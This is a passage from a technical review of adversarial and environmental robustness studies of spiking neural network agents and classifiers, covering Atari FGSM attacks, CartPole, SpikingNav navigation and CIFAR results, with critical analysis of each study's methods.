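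Chen and colleagues compared this readout, the maximum voltage, with two others on four games. It scored higher than the average voltage in all four. A readout based on firing rates did about as well as the maximum voltage, scoring higher in Atlantis and Beam Rider and lower in Boxing and Breakout. They chose the maximum voltage over firing rates because of the hardware each needs, and resistance to attack was not a factor. A neuromorphic chip, which is built for spiking networks, already stores the voltage as charge in a capacitor, while firing rates would need additional conventional hardware.

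The spiking units fire in about 10% to 20% of the eight steps, so an average unit sends roughly one pulse per image. Both networks trained for 20 million frames with the same learning rate and a memory of one million frames.

### The attack on 17 games

Chen and colleagues made both policies greedy for the attack. They changed the pixel values with FGSM, in up to 50 steps, to make the agent choose a different action. The table shows seven of the 17 games, with random-play scores from the paper's appendix.

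| Game | Random play | DQN, clean → attacked | DQN decay rate | Spiking, clean → attacked | Spiking decay rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 12,850 | 2,945,880 → 22,543 | 99.2% | 2,481,620 → 34,667 | 98.6% |
| Beam Rider | 364 | 5,212 → 2,055 | 60.6% | 5,189 → 4,198 | 19.1% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 249.9 → 1.2 | 99.5% | 360.8 → 19.3 | 94.7% |
| Crazy Climber | 10,781 | 85,397 → 19,390 | 77.3% | 93,753 → 82,933 | 11.5% |
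| Kangaroo | 52 | 6,493 → 1,293 | 80.1% | 6,140 → 1,755 | 71.4% |
| Pong | −20.7 | −20.5 → −20.7 | – | 19.1 → 4.8 | 74.9% |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 276,040 → 43,437 | 84.3% | 441,615 → 441,593 | 0.01% |

Excluding Pong and Tennis, where clean scores are negative, the spiking network had a lower decay rate than the DQN in all 15 remaining games. Its median decay rate was 19%, compared with 61% for the DQN. If each network were equally likely to win each game, the spiking network would win all 15 about once in 33,000 tries, so luck in individual games is an unlikely explanation. But all 15 comparisons share the same training settings and attack, so a flaw in either could bias all the results.

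The spiking network still lost a smaller share than the DQN in all 15 games when the loss is divided by the margin over random play instead of the whole clean score. This addresses a possible flaw in the decay rate, which favours agents that start close to random play. In Name This Game, the DQN lost 121% of its margin, falling from 4,647 to 1,796 points, while random play scores 2,292. An attacker who keeps steering an agent away from its preferred action can evidently make it play worse than chance.

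The percentages are also a poor guide to how well the attacked agents played. In Atlantis, the spiking network lost 98.6% of its points but still scored more than the human average of 29,028. A good agent can probably keep a game going for a very long time, so ending it earlier removes nearly all the points even if the agent still plays respectably. In Pong, the spiking network lost three quarters of its score but still beat the built-in opponent on average. In Breakout, however, it fell to 19.3 points, much closer to random play than to its clean score, so any protection the network has is far from general.

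### An unknown budget

The main text gives no value for the budget ε, so the results can't be compared with those of other studies, such as Zhang and colleagues, who used 1/255. The size of the advantage is also hard to interpret, because it was measured at a single unknown budget and could differ at others. Suppose that one policy collapses at a budget of 0.5 grey levels and another at 0.8. A test at 0.6 would show a total loss for the first and none for the second, while a test at 1 would show a total loss for both. The very large difference in Video Pinball could therefore reflect a modest difference in the budget that each network can withstand. In Breakout and Atlantis, where both networks lost nearly everything, a smaller budget might have shown a wider gap.

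It is also unclear from the description whether the 50 repetitions can together change a pixel by more than ε. The formula has no projection, the operation in PGD that keeps the total change within ε. If the moves add up, a pixel can change by as much as 50ε, about a fifth of the full brightness range when ε is 1/255. An attack that stops as soon as the action changes would then make larger changes against the network that is harder to fool. In that case, the spiking network may have faced larger perturbations and still kept more of its score, which would strengthen the result.

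If the attack does keep each pixel within ε of its original value, the repetitions add less than one might expect from their number. Each step is as large as the whole budget, so apart from clipping at black and white, a pixel can only be at its original value or at one of the two limits. PGD takes smaller steps, so it can also try the values in between. Chen and colleagues report only game scores, but knowing how often the attack changed the action and how much it changed the pixels would help to settle this. In their description of the test, they also don't say how many games they averaged for each score.

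### A DQN that had not learned Pong

The DQN in this comparison scored −20.5 in Pong before the attack, almost the lowest possible score. Other groups have trained the same kind of network much more successfully. In *Human-Level Control through Directly-Trained Deep Spiking Q-Networks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues trained a DQN and their own spiking Q-network on the same 17 games for 50 million time steps. A time step usually covers four frames, so this was probably several times as much play as in the study by Chen and colleagues. Both groups report clean scores:

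| Game | DQN, Chen and colleagues | DQN, Liu and colleagues | Spiking, Chen and colleagues | Spiking, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 21.2 | 96.1 | 82.7 | 95.3 |
| Breakout | 261.4 | 425.4 | 368.1 | 386.5 |
| Gopher | 3,204 | 10,553 | 4,233 | 10,107 |
| Pong | −20.5 | 20.2 | 19.5 | 20.3 |
| Road Runner | 2,600 | 54,597 | 27,726 | 48,983 |
| Star Gunner | 1,133 | 51,070 | 1,658 | 57,687 |

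With longer training, the spiking network's advantage on clean games largely disappears. Liu and colleagues' spiking network beat the DQN in four games, scored within 5% of it in nine and did worse in four. The large differences Chen and colleagues found may therefore mean that the spiking network learned faster under their settings, not that it can reach higher scores.

A weak baseline could affect the attack results in either direction. It can keep the decay rate low. In Star Gunner, the DQN scored 1,117 points and random play scores 664, so a fall to random play would have been a loss of only 41%. But a poorly trained network may also be easier to attack. Chen and colleagues report that the scores of some DQNs declined during training because the networks overestimated their Q-values. This can happen because the training target uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, which tends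 to be too high by chance. A network whose Q-values are inflated and still shifting might react more strongly to small pixel changes than one whose Q-values have settled.

The comparison is fairer in Atlantis, Beam Rider, Crazy Climber, James Bond, Kangaroo and Space Invaders, where the two networks' clean scores were within about 16% of each other. The spiking network lost a smaller share of its score than the DQN in all six games, and less than half the DQN's share in four of them. In Beam Rider, where the clean scores differed by less than 1%, the spiking network lost 19% and the DQN lost 61%. Differences in playing strength therefore cannot fully explain the results. However, similar scores don't guarantee that both networks were trained equally well. The most informative additional test would be to attack a DQN trained as long and as successfully as the one Liu and colleagues used.

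Chen and colleagues also attacked only one trained network of each kind per game, although they had trained three. The choice of network can matter a lot. In Krull, the DQN averaged 34,698 points over three training runs with a standard deviation of 37,316, so at least one run must have scored very differently from the others. Attacking all three would have shown whether the decay rates vary as much as the clean scores.

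Chen and colleagues also converted their trained DQNs into spiking networks and published clean scores for them, but did not attack the converted networks. Because a converted network takes its weights from the DQN, attacking it would have helped to separate the effect of the spikes from the effect of training. If the converted networks had lost as much as the DQNs, the advantage of the directly trained networks would more likely have come from their learned weights than from the spikes. Chen and colleagues also did not test a DQN trained to resist perturbations, although Zhang and colleagues had published such a method in 2020.

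### Robustness in the sense of fixed settings

Liu and colleagues also claim robustness, but they did not perturb any images. Their evidence is that they kept the spiking network's settings the same across all 17 games. They compared it with converted networks, whose scaling percentile they fixed at 99.9 instead of choosing it for each game as Tan and colleagues had. Their network scored higher than the converted one in 15 games, tied in Tennis and did worse in Gopher.

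In Star Gunner, their converted network scored 1,177 points, 2.3% of the DQN's score. The converted network of Tan and colleagues had kept 95% of the DQN's score in the same game with the same percentile. A weakness of conversion, then, is that a scaling rule that works for one trained network can evidently fail for another. But a network that is insensitive to such settings may still be sensitive to damaged images.

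They also measured what they call stability, the standard deviation of the score over 30 plays of a game relative to the average score, where lower means more stable. The directly trained spiking network was more stable than the converted one in 12 games. Compared with the DQN, it was more stable in six games, about equal in two and less stable in nine, yet the paper concludes that it surpasses the DQN in stability. The measure captures how much the score varies with random starting conditions and random actions, with intact images.

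The network runs for 64 steps, compared with eight in Chen and colleagues' design. It also differs in computing each Q-value as a weighted sum of the firing rates of the 512 units in the last hidden layer. The Q-values can therefore take more than the 65 values possible for a single unit's firing rate.

Liu and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that leaky units suit such a network better than non-leaky ones. A non-leaky unit with a threshold of 1 reaches its highest firing rate at an input of 1, so it cannot distinguish 1.2 from 1.8 unless the weights are rescaled, as in conversion. A leaky unit starting from zero reaches a voltage of $X/\tau$ after one step, so with a steady input it fires at every step only if

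$$X\ge\tau V_{\text{th}}.$$

With their settings of τ = 2 and a threshold of 1, this limit is 2, so the unit can still respond differently to inputs of 1.2 and 1.8. They conclude that leaky units handle a wider range of inputs and generalise better.

However, the leaky unit's dead zone covers the inputs below 1, where the non-leaky unit works best, so at these settings its range is higher but no wider. A larger τ would widen it. The argument may help explain why direct training works without rescaling, since training can move the inputs into whatever range the units have, but it gives no reason to expect resistance to damaged images. If a ceiling on the firing rate protects a network from large disturbances, as may have happened in the Breakout bar test, raising the ceiling would weaken that protection.

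### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

A leaky unit can transmit information about a steady input between 1 and 2, but only very coarsely within eight steps. The table gives its responses for τ = 2, a threshold of 1 and a reset to zero.

| Steady input | Steps at which the unit fires | Pulses in eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.004 | None | 0 |
| 1.004 to 1.067 | One of steps 5 to 8 | 1 |
| 1.067 to 1.143 | 4 and 8 | 2 |
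| 1.143 to 1.333 | 3 and 6 | 2 |
| 1.333 to 2 | 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 4 |
| 2 or more | Every step | 8 |

The first layer of a network like this receives the same image at every step, so the table describes its units exactly. A unit's output stays the same when its input rises from 1.6 to 1.9, but doubles when the input rises from 1.99 to 2. The layer has 12,800 units if the filters are those Liu and colleagues describe, and a small change to every pixel will often push a few units past a point where their output jumps. Whether this changes the action depends on the later layers.

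These flat stretches could actually make a policy more robust, because many small changes have no effect on it, but they do not guarantee safety. *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) cites earlier work in which spiking image classifiers with constant input were vulnerable to attack, and other work suggesting that replacing fixed pixel values with random pulses may help.

The flat stretches are also why an attacker needs a surrogate gradient, since the Q-values stay exactly the same until a first-layer unit changes its response. FGSM uses the true gradient against the DQN but a surrogate designed for training against the spiking network, so the attack may not be equally effective on both.

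### How a surrogate can mislead an attack

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so the surrogate's overall scale does not affect it. But if the surrogate gives the paths through the network the wrong relative weights, a sign can flip, and the attack then changes that pixel in the wrong direction. A small invented example shows how this can happen.

Take one pixel that feeds two spiking units at a single simulation step. Unit A is 0.1 below its threshold and unit B is 0.3 below. Raising the pixel by the attacker's budget adds 0.05 to the voltage of A and 0.4 to that of B, so B fires and A does not. A pulse from B narrows the action gap by 1, while a pulse from A would widen it by 5. The attacker should raise the pixel. With the arctangent surrogate, whose slope is about 0.91 at A and 0.53 at B, the predicted change in the gap is

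$$0.91\times0.05\times5-0.53\times0.4\times1\approx+0.016.$$

The prediction has the wrong sign. It includes a contribution from A for a pulse that never occurs, so the attacker lowers the pixel, and neither unit fires. Repeating the step does not correct the mistake. Both voltages are now further below the threshold, and the next prediction is about +0.14, so the attacker lowers the pixel again.

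Now let the attacker use a flatter surrogate. Liu and colleagues write the arctangent version with an adjustable steepness α:

$$\sigma'_\alpha(u)=\frac{\alpha}{2\left[1+\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right]}.$$

Setting α to 2 gives the function that both groups used for training. With the same network and budget but α set to 1 in the attacker's stand-in, the slopes are 0.49 at A and 0.41 at B, and the predicted change is about −0.04. The attacker therefore raises the pixel, which makes B fire and narrows the gap.

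An attacker can try several surrogates, not just the one used in training, and experiments on image classifiers show that the choice can make a large difference. Chen and colleagues do not report trying more than one, so their spiking network may have kept its score partly because the attack often moved pixels in the wrong direction.

The results offer evidence both for and against this explanation. In Breakout, the attack removed 95% of the score, so the surrogate must have given useful directions at least some of the time. But in Video Pinball the average score of 441,615 fell by only 22 points, and in Star Gunner the score went from 1,717 to 1,714. Video Pinball scores normally vary far more than that. Liu and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 177,000 over 30 games for their spiking network, so two independent sets of 30 games would typically differ by about 46,000 points.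 A difference of 22 suggests that Chen and colleagues replayed the same games and that the attack changed hardly any actions that mattered, either because the policy was robust or because the attack failed.

Several simple checks could have told these apart, but Chen and colleagues report none of them. One is to compute perturbations on the DQN and apply them to the spiking network. If they did more damage than the white-box attack, the surrogate would be at fault, because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. Another is to add noise with random signs and the same maximum size. If that lowered the score about as much as FGSM did, the computed directions would be almost worthless. A third is to raise the maximum perturbation size step by step, which should eventually ruin any policy. A score that stayed high even with large changes would point to a broken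 attack. The genetic algorithm that Qu and colleagues used on standard policies needs no gradients, so it could search for harmful pixels in a spiking network just as it does in a DQN.

### After 2022

No attack on a spiking Atari agent appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Research on spiking Q-networks continues, as in *Common-Mode Errors Limit Low-Timestep Deep Spiking Q-Networks* (2026), but newer attacks have mostly targeted image classifiers. The results of these attacks give little reason to think direct training alone makes a spiking network safe. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), FGSM reduced an undefended classifier to 5.92% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The attack in *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) fooled the networks on every sample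 tested, although it altered input pulses rather than ordinary pixels.

A mathematical guarantee would avoid the problem of misleading gradients. *SpikingNav* (2026), a study of spiking policies for navigation, derives one for a network that carries its voltages over from one moment to the next. It sums the disturbance in each unit over time. If the total is too small to push any voltage across its threshold, the pattern of pulses stays the same, and the outputs that determine the action can change only by a limited amount.

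For a network like that of Chen and colleagues, which can start afresh with each image, a similar condition is easy to write down. If a first-layer unit has input weights $w$ and its steady input lies a distance $m$ from the nearest boundary in the table of responses, no perturbation within the budget can change its pulses as long as

$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1<m.$$

If this holds for all first-layer units, no attack can change the chosen action. With 12,800 units, at least one is likely to lie very close to a boundary, so the condition would probably hold only for tiny budgets. A more useful guarantee would require tracking the few changed pulses through the later layers and showing that they cannot close the action gap. Computing it for both networks at the same budget would allow a comparison that doesn't depend on a surrogate.

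## Spiking controllers outside Atari: pole balancing and navigation

Results on other control tasks are mixed. Akl, Sandamirskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Porting Deep Spiking Q-Networks to neuromorphic chip Loihi*, trained spiking Q-networks on two classic balancing problems and then changed the physics of the simulation. They write that they did not see the improved robustness reported for the converted Breakout network, which had kept more of its score when a bar hid part of the screen. A 2026 study of indoor navigation did find an advantage for a spiking agent when camera images were damaged.

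### A pole of the wrong length

In CartPole, a pole is hinged to a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. Its four observations are the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and velocity of the pole. The agent earns one point per time step until the pole tips more than 15 degrees or 200 steps have passed. In Acrobot, two linked rods hang from a bar, and the agent applies torque at the joint between them to swing the lower rod up to a target height. It observes six numbers and loses one point per step, for at most 500 steps.

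Akl and colleagues gave the standard and spiking networks the same layout, with two hidden layers of 64 units for CartPole and 256 for Acrobot. They trained the spiking networks directly with surrogate gradients and ran them for ten simulation steps per decision in CartPole and four in Acrobot. They call the units leaky but list both decay factors as 1, so the units lose neither current nor voltage between steps and lack the leak that may have kept weak inputs from affecting the Breakout network. As in the Atari networks of Chen and colleagues, the Q-values are voltages of output units that never fire. The program resets the whole network after every decision, so nothing carries over from one observation to the next.

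Another version ran on Loihi, Intel's research chip for spiking networks. The chip accepts only 8-bit weights, so during training the network chose its actions with rounded weights, while the algorithm updated more precise copies. The network did as well on the chip as it did in simulation with the same rounded weights.

For the robustness test, Akl and colleagues drew the physical properties at random from these ranges:

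| Task | Property | Value in training | Range in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Force of a push | 10 | 5 to 15 |
| CartPole | Length of the pole | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| CartPole | Mass of the pole | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Acrobot | Length, mass and moment of inertia of the rods | 1 each | 0.75 to 1.25 each |

The altered versions come from the test suite of *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each published average covers 500 runs, apparently 100 for each of five trained networks.

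On unaltered CartPole, every type of network reached the maximum score of 200. With altered physics, both the standard and the spiking networks scored slightly lower and varied more. On Acrobot, the standard DQN outperformed the spiking networks. The spiking networks had also learned the task more slowly and less steadily, so their lower scores may reflect weaker play rather than greater sensitivity to the changes. The paper charts these results without exact figures, so it is hard to compare how much each network's score fell.

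The changes to CartPole are larger than the small drop suggests. In the standard simulation, a push of force $F$ gives an upright pole at rest an angular acceleration of size

$$a=\frac{3F}{\ell\,(4M+m)},$$

where $M=1$ is the mass of the cart, $m$ the mass of the pole and $\ell$ the length in the table. With the training values this is 14.6 radians per second squared. At the extremes of the test ranges it is 4.4 or 44.4, so a push can have less than a third or about three times its usual effect. The networks probably coped because the task is forgiving. The agent only chooses a direction, and pushing the cart back under the falling pole is usually right whatever the force. *Network Randomization* (2019) used a harsher CartPole test, with forces as low as 1 or as high as 20 and lengths from 0.05 to 1.0. Ranges like these might have separated the two kinds of network more clearly.

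### Altered physics and altered input

The CartPole test does not repeat the Breakout test. In Breakout, the ball moved as usual but the network received a damaged image. In CartPole, the network received four correct numbers but the cart and pole moved differently. If $\pi$ is the policy, $P$ the rule that produces the next state and $\nu$ the damage to the observation, the two cases are

$$\text{altered input:}\quad a=\pi(\nu(s)),\;\; s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)\qquad\quad \text{altered physics:}\quad a=\pi(s),\;\; s'\sim \tilde P(\cdot\mid s,a).$$

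Altering the physics adds no error to the input, so it doesn't help that a firing threshold might stop small input errors from reaching the next layer. The policy fails because its weights encode how to balance a different pole. To adjust, an agent would have to measure how far the pole turned after its last push. Neither network could do this, because each received one observation at a time and kept nothing from earlier ones.

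Akl and colleagues' result is therefore not evidence against the Breakout finding, which gives no reason to expect spikes to help with altered physics. Akl, Ergene and colleagues (2023) report in *Toward robust and scalable deep spiking reinforcement learning* that changing the weights through further training with a reward-based learning rule restored the spiking networks' performance in the altered environments.

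In *Fully Spiking Neural Network for Legged Robots*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added random noise to the speed commands of a simulated walking robot and compared a spiking policy with a standard one. At a commanded speed of 0.4 and a noise level of 0.3, the robot with the standard policy fell over, while the robot with the spiking policy kept walking smoothly. The researchers credit the firing threshold with filtering out the noise.

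The comparison is hard to interpret. The spiking policy represents each input with a population of units, and the description of the noise test does not specify whether the standard policy had a similar encoding or size. The evidence is a plot of one robot's speed. Since the underlying command was constant, a standard policy that averaged the last few commands would also have removed much of the noise. The navigation study describes its standard network more fully.

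### Finding objects with a damaged camera

*SpikingNav* tests agents in simulated apartments, using tasks and image damage from an earlier benchmark by Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *RobustNav*. In PointNav, the agent has to reach a given position and always knows its direction and distance. In ObjectNav, it has to find an object such as a television or a mug using only its camera. It moves in steps of 25 cm, turns by 30 degrees, and must announce that it has arrived. An ObjectNav attempt succeeds if the agent stops within a metre of the object and has it in view. A second measure also takes the length of the route into account:

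$$\text{SPL}=\text{average of}\;\; \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}}\cdot\frac{l}{\max(l,p)},$$

where $l$ is the shortest possible route and $p$ the one the agent took. A successful agent that walks twice as far as necessary gets half a point.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues altered both images and physics, so their results for standard agents show how much the two can differ.

| Change in the test | PointNav success | ObjectNav success |
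|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 31.1% |
| Forward steps drift to one side | 95.7% | 29.7% |
| Steps and turns vary randomly in size | 94.7% | 30.9% |
| One turning direction stops working | 20.6% | 4.2% |
| Low light | 94.4% | 10.8% |
| Image out of focus | 75.9% | 5.0% |
| Dirt or drops on the lens | 33.6% | 6.8% |

The ObjectNav agent was almost unaffected by drifting or irregular steps but lost most of its success in low light, probably because an agent that sees clearly can correct its course after a bad step. With a damaged image, it may recognise neither its mistake nor the object it is looking for. Robustness to one kind of change is therefore weak evidence of robustness to the other, even in the same agent.

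*SpikingNav* tests only damaged images, of seven kinds: the three in the table, plus motion blur, speckle noise, a cracked lens, and a field of view half as wide as in training. Some mostly distort the image, while the narrower view hides part of the scene.

### A policy that acts on voltages

The spiking agent has two parts. A spiking image encoder runs for four simulation steps on each frame, and two further layers combine its output with a representation of the goal, giving 1,568 numbers $r_t$. The policy then updates its voltages once per frame:

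$$v_t=\lambda u_{t-1}+W_h u_{t-1}+W_r r_t,\qquad u_t=\begin{cases}v_t & \text{if } v_t<\vartheta\\ 0 & \text{if } v_t\ge\vartheta,\end{cases}$$

where the second rule is the usual reset at the threshold $\vartheta$, applied to each unit separately. The first term carries over part of the unit's old voltage, the second adds input from the old voltages of all units, and the third adds what the camera sees now. The program does not clear the voltages between frames, so the policy has a memory of what it saw before.

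The network computes its action probabilities from the voltages $u_t$, and its recurrent connections transmit voltages rather than spikes. Firing only triggers the reset. The policy is therefore equivalent to a standard recurrent network with an unusual activation function, which passes on any value below the threshold and replaces any value above it with zero. Spikes carry information only in the image encoder.

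The standard agent also has memory, because its policy is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard layer that learns how much of its old state to keep at each step. Its image encoder is a ResNet-18, a common image network. *SpikingNav* also tests two hybrids in which only one part is spiking. The table shows ObjectNav success, with SPL in brackets. The last column shows the average across the seven kinds of image damage.

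| Image encoder | Policy | Clean images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | GRU | 31.05% (14.26) | 8.45% (3.59) |
| Spiking | GRU | 30.70% (15.30) | 9.58% (4.74) |
| Standard | Spiking | 31.00% (12.60) | 10.20% (4.25) |
| Spiking | Spiking | 34.12% (16.20) | 13.71% (5.67) |

With damaged images, the fully spiking agent lost 60% of its clean success rate, while the standard agent lost 73%. The spiking agent did clearly better than the standard one with motion blur, defocus and the cracked lens, and slightly worse with the narrower view. It still failed in six out of seven attempts with damaged images, so this is a moderate improvement on a very low score. On clean PointNav, the spiking agent reached the target almost as often as the standard one (96.5% against 98.2%) but took less direct routes, with an SPL of 72.9 against 82.1.

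The spiking encoder has an advantage only when it is part of an agent that moves and sees many frames. As a classifier of ordinary photographs, it is about as accurate as the non-spiking encoder on clean images but less accurate on damaged ones, at 31.3% compared with 34.4%. Each spiking part alone adds between one and two percentage points to the agent's success rate with damaged images, and the two together add more than five. *SpikingNav* takes this as a sign that the parts complement each other, though with so few agents the extra gain could also be due to one unusually successful training run.

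### How closely the agents match

The spiking agent has 12.1 million parameters and the standard one has 14 million, so a larger network cannot explain the improvement. According to the paper, the standard agent is a re-implementation of the 2021 agent and uses the same data processing, training and evaluation as the spiking one.

However, all four of its ObjectNav figures match the 2021 results to the second decimal place, if one averages the seven published scores for damaged images. A newly trained network would be very unlikely to match them so closely. The simulated motors are slightly random, so even when Chattopadhyay and colleagues averaged three evaluation runs, they got a clean success rate of 31.78% instead of 31.05%. The ObjectNav baseline figures therefore probably come from the original study, in which case differences in software or training between 2021 and 2026 may account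 for part of the gap. The PointNav figures differ from the published ones, which suggests that they came from a new standard agent.

Luck in the evaluation is a less likely explanation, because average success with damaged images across the three runs of the 2021 study was 8.58%, almost the same as the original 8.45%. But *SpikingNav* does not report how much results vary between separately trained agents. Training each agent a second time could show whether a difference of five percentage points is larger than that normal variation.

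The encoders may also have been trained differently. The 2021 agent's ResNet-18 was trained on photographs and then fixed, so only the later layers learned to navigate. It is unclear from the main description of the spiking agent whether its encoder was also fixed. If that encoder kept learning during navigation, the spiking agent would have had an advantage unrelated to spikes.

### When a disturbance leaves the spikes unchanged

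The proof of the guarantee in *SpikingNav* compares two runs of the same network from equal starting voltages, one with clean input and one with disturbed input.

Suppose the damage changes each unit's camera input at step $t$ by at most $\delta_t$. After the first step, each unit's voltage differs between the clean and damaged runs by at most $\delta_1$. If every voltage in the clean run is more than $\delta_1$ from the threshold, the same units fire in both runs. Units that fire reset to zero, which removes the difference in their voltages. The other units carry their difference into the next step.

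The recurrent connections can enlarge the differences. Let $\rho$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix $\lambda I+W_h$. One step of recurrence can multiply the largest difference by at most $\rho$, and the new frame adds up to $\delta_t$. The total possible disturbance is therefore

$$B_t=\rho B_{t-1}+\delta_t,\qquad B_0=0.$$

The same units fire in both runs as long as, at every step,

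$$B_t<\min_i|v_{t,i}-\vartheta|.$$

The right-hand side is the distance between the threshold and the closest unit in the clean run. While the condition holds, the scores that determine the action probabilities each change by at most $\|W_\pi\|_\infty B_t$, where $W_\pi$ contains the output weights. The top-ranked action stays the same if its score exceeds the next highest by more than twice this amount.

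The invented example below uses a single unit with a threshold of 1 to show how memory affects the condition. In both cases, the clean voltage approaches 0.6 and the damage adds 0.1 to the input at every step.

| Step | Clean, ρ = 0.5 | Disturbed, ρ = 0.5 | Clean, ρ = 0.9 | Disturbed, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.114 | 0.304 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.700 | 0.163 | 0.434 |
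| 9 | 0.599 | 0.798 | 0.368 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.799 | 0.391 | 1.042, fires and resets to 0 |

For a steady disturbance $\delta$ and $\rho<1$, the total approaches $\delta/(1-\rho)$. This limit is 0.2 for the unit with the shorter memory, which never gets close to the threshold. For the unit with the longer memory, the limit is 1.0, and the condition fails at step 10. A policy with a longer memory also accumulates more of the disturbance. If $\rho$ is 1 or more, the total from a steady disturbance has no upper limit in this calculation.

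The condition also fails if even one unit is very close to the threshold, a weakness that spiking image classifiers share. Suppose a policy has 512 units, as many as the GRU, with distances to the threshold spread evenly between 0 and 1. The closest unit would be about 0.002 away on average, and the condition has to hold at every step of an attempt, which can last 300 steps. Recurrence also makes the condition harder to meet. With 512 recurrent weights per unit and an average size of 0.01, $\rho$ would be about 5, and the disturbance could grow fivefold with each frame. *SpikingNav* does not report $\rho$ or the distances in its trained policy. The image damage in its tests is also severe, so the condition may not have held in any of them.

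Crossing the threshold can do a lot of harm or very little. If a disturbance of 0.01 raises a voltage from 0.99 to 1, the unit resets and its voltage changes by 0.99. In the table, the reset reduces an error that had built up over ten steps, so the two voltages differ by 0.39 at step 10 instead of 0.65. Resets may therefore help a policy recover from accumulated error, but the proof does not cover this effect because it assumes that the disturbance causes no extra resets.

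The proof also gives no reason to prefer spiking units. If ReLU or tanh units replaced the reset rule, the activation function could never increase the difference between the two runs. The voltages would stay within $B_t$ of each other, however close they came to any threshold. A simple standard recurrent network therefore has the same guarantee without the extra condition. The argument does not carry over directly to a GRU, because its gates multiply signals.

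### Spikes or a different kind of memory

Memory alone cannot explain the spiking agent's advantage, because the GRU has memory too. But the two policies remember in different ways. A GRU updates its state by

$$h_t=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot \tilde h_t,$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is a proposed new state and the gate $z_t$, with values between 0 and 1, determines how much of it to accept. The gate depends on the current image. A damaged frame can therefore supply false information and also open the gate, which erases what the network had remembered. In the spiking policy, the decay factor λ is fixed and only a unit's own firing clears its voltage. This might protect its memory better, but the protection would come from the missing gates and not from spikes.

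*SpikingNav* suggests that the voltages smooth out brief disturbances. This would explain resistance to random noise, which changes from frame to frame, better than resistance to a cracked lens or a camera that is permanently out of focus, yet the spiking agent did particularly well with both of these lasting faults. Smoothing could still help with them if the damage confuses the encoder from some viewpoints but not others.

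A recurrent network without gates or resets would help to separate these explanations, but *SpikingNav* does not test one. Such a network could keep the same connections and decay factor and use a ReLU or tanh activation. If it matched the spiking policy on damaged images, the gates would be the likely cause of the GRU's weakness. If it did worse, the reset would probably explain more of the spiking policy's advantage. *SpikingNav* also does not test the spiking policy with its voltages cleared after every frame, which would show how much the policy relies on memory.

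The decision to stop may also matter. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that damaged images often made their ObjectNav agent announce its arrival too early. With an out-of-focus camera and drifting steps, it succeeded in 4.6% of attempts. When the program stopped it automatically as soon as the object was within range and in view, success rose by almost 14 percentage points, more than twice the spiking agent's advantage with damaged images. An agent could therefore look much more robust just by being slower to announce its arrival. Counting both agents' false announcements would show whether this happened, but *SpikingNav* reports only success and route length.

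## What stronger attacks show about spiking image classifiers

Most attacks on spiking networks have targeted image classifiers. A classifier gives one answer per picture, so its accuracy under attack is easier to interpret than a game score or a navigation success rate. Several groups have also attacked the same spiking classifier with more than one method, and the results differ a lot between methods.

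### Early results on small photographs

*A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Panda and colleagues, 2019) compared three versions of a nine-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten categories. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 89.5% for the standard version, 85.6% for a converted spiking version and 87.1% for a directly trained spiking version. White-box FGSM with a budget of 8/255 lowered accuracy by 27.8 percentage points for the standard network, 43.5 for the converted one and 35.5 for the directly trained one. The spiking networks did better than the standard one in black-box tests, where the attacker computed the perturbations on a separate network and showed all three the same altered pictures.

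Sharmin and colleagues attacked a spiking network by copying its weights into a ReLU network and computing the gradient there. This attack used the weights but ignored the resets and spike timing. A year later, in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020) used surrogate gradients instead. They compared a standard network, a copy converted to a spiking network, and a converted copy trained further with spikes. The table shows the percentage of images each network classified correctly. The attack was PGD with seven steps and a budget of 8/255, and the black-box perturbations came from a separately trained standard network.

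| Network and data | Attack | Standard | Converted | Converted, then trained with spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | None | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.3 |
| | White-box | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| | Black-box | 9.3 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | None | 88.0 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| | White-box | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| | Black-box | 41.5 | 41.6 | 46.5 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | None | 67.1 | 66.8 | 64.4 |
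| | White-box | 8.5 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| | Black-box | 15.6 | 15.8 | 16.5 |

Conversion alone did not help. Further training with spikes raised accuracy under the white-box attack on CIFAR-10 by two or three percentage points, but the network still misclassified more than 95% of the images. On CIFAR-100, the standard network did better than the spiking one.

The black-box advantage was larger, at up to 6.7 points, but it partly depends on which network supplies the perturbations. Perturbations from a standard network may transfer more easily to another standard network than to a spiking one, because the two standard networks have more in common. In a further test on VGG5, the spike-trained network led the standard one by 5.0 points when the perturbations came from a standard network, and by 3.2 when they came from another spike-trained network. The accuracies in this test differ from those in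 the table, although the set-up appears to be the same. The standard network scored 4.7% instead of 9.3%, and the converted network now beat the spike-trained one, by 11.6% to 9.7%. An advantage of a few points is hard to trust when results differ this much between two runs of a test.

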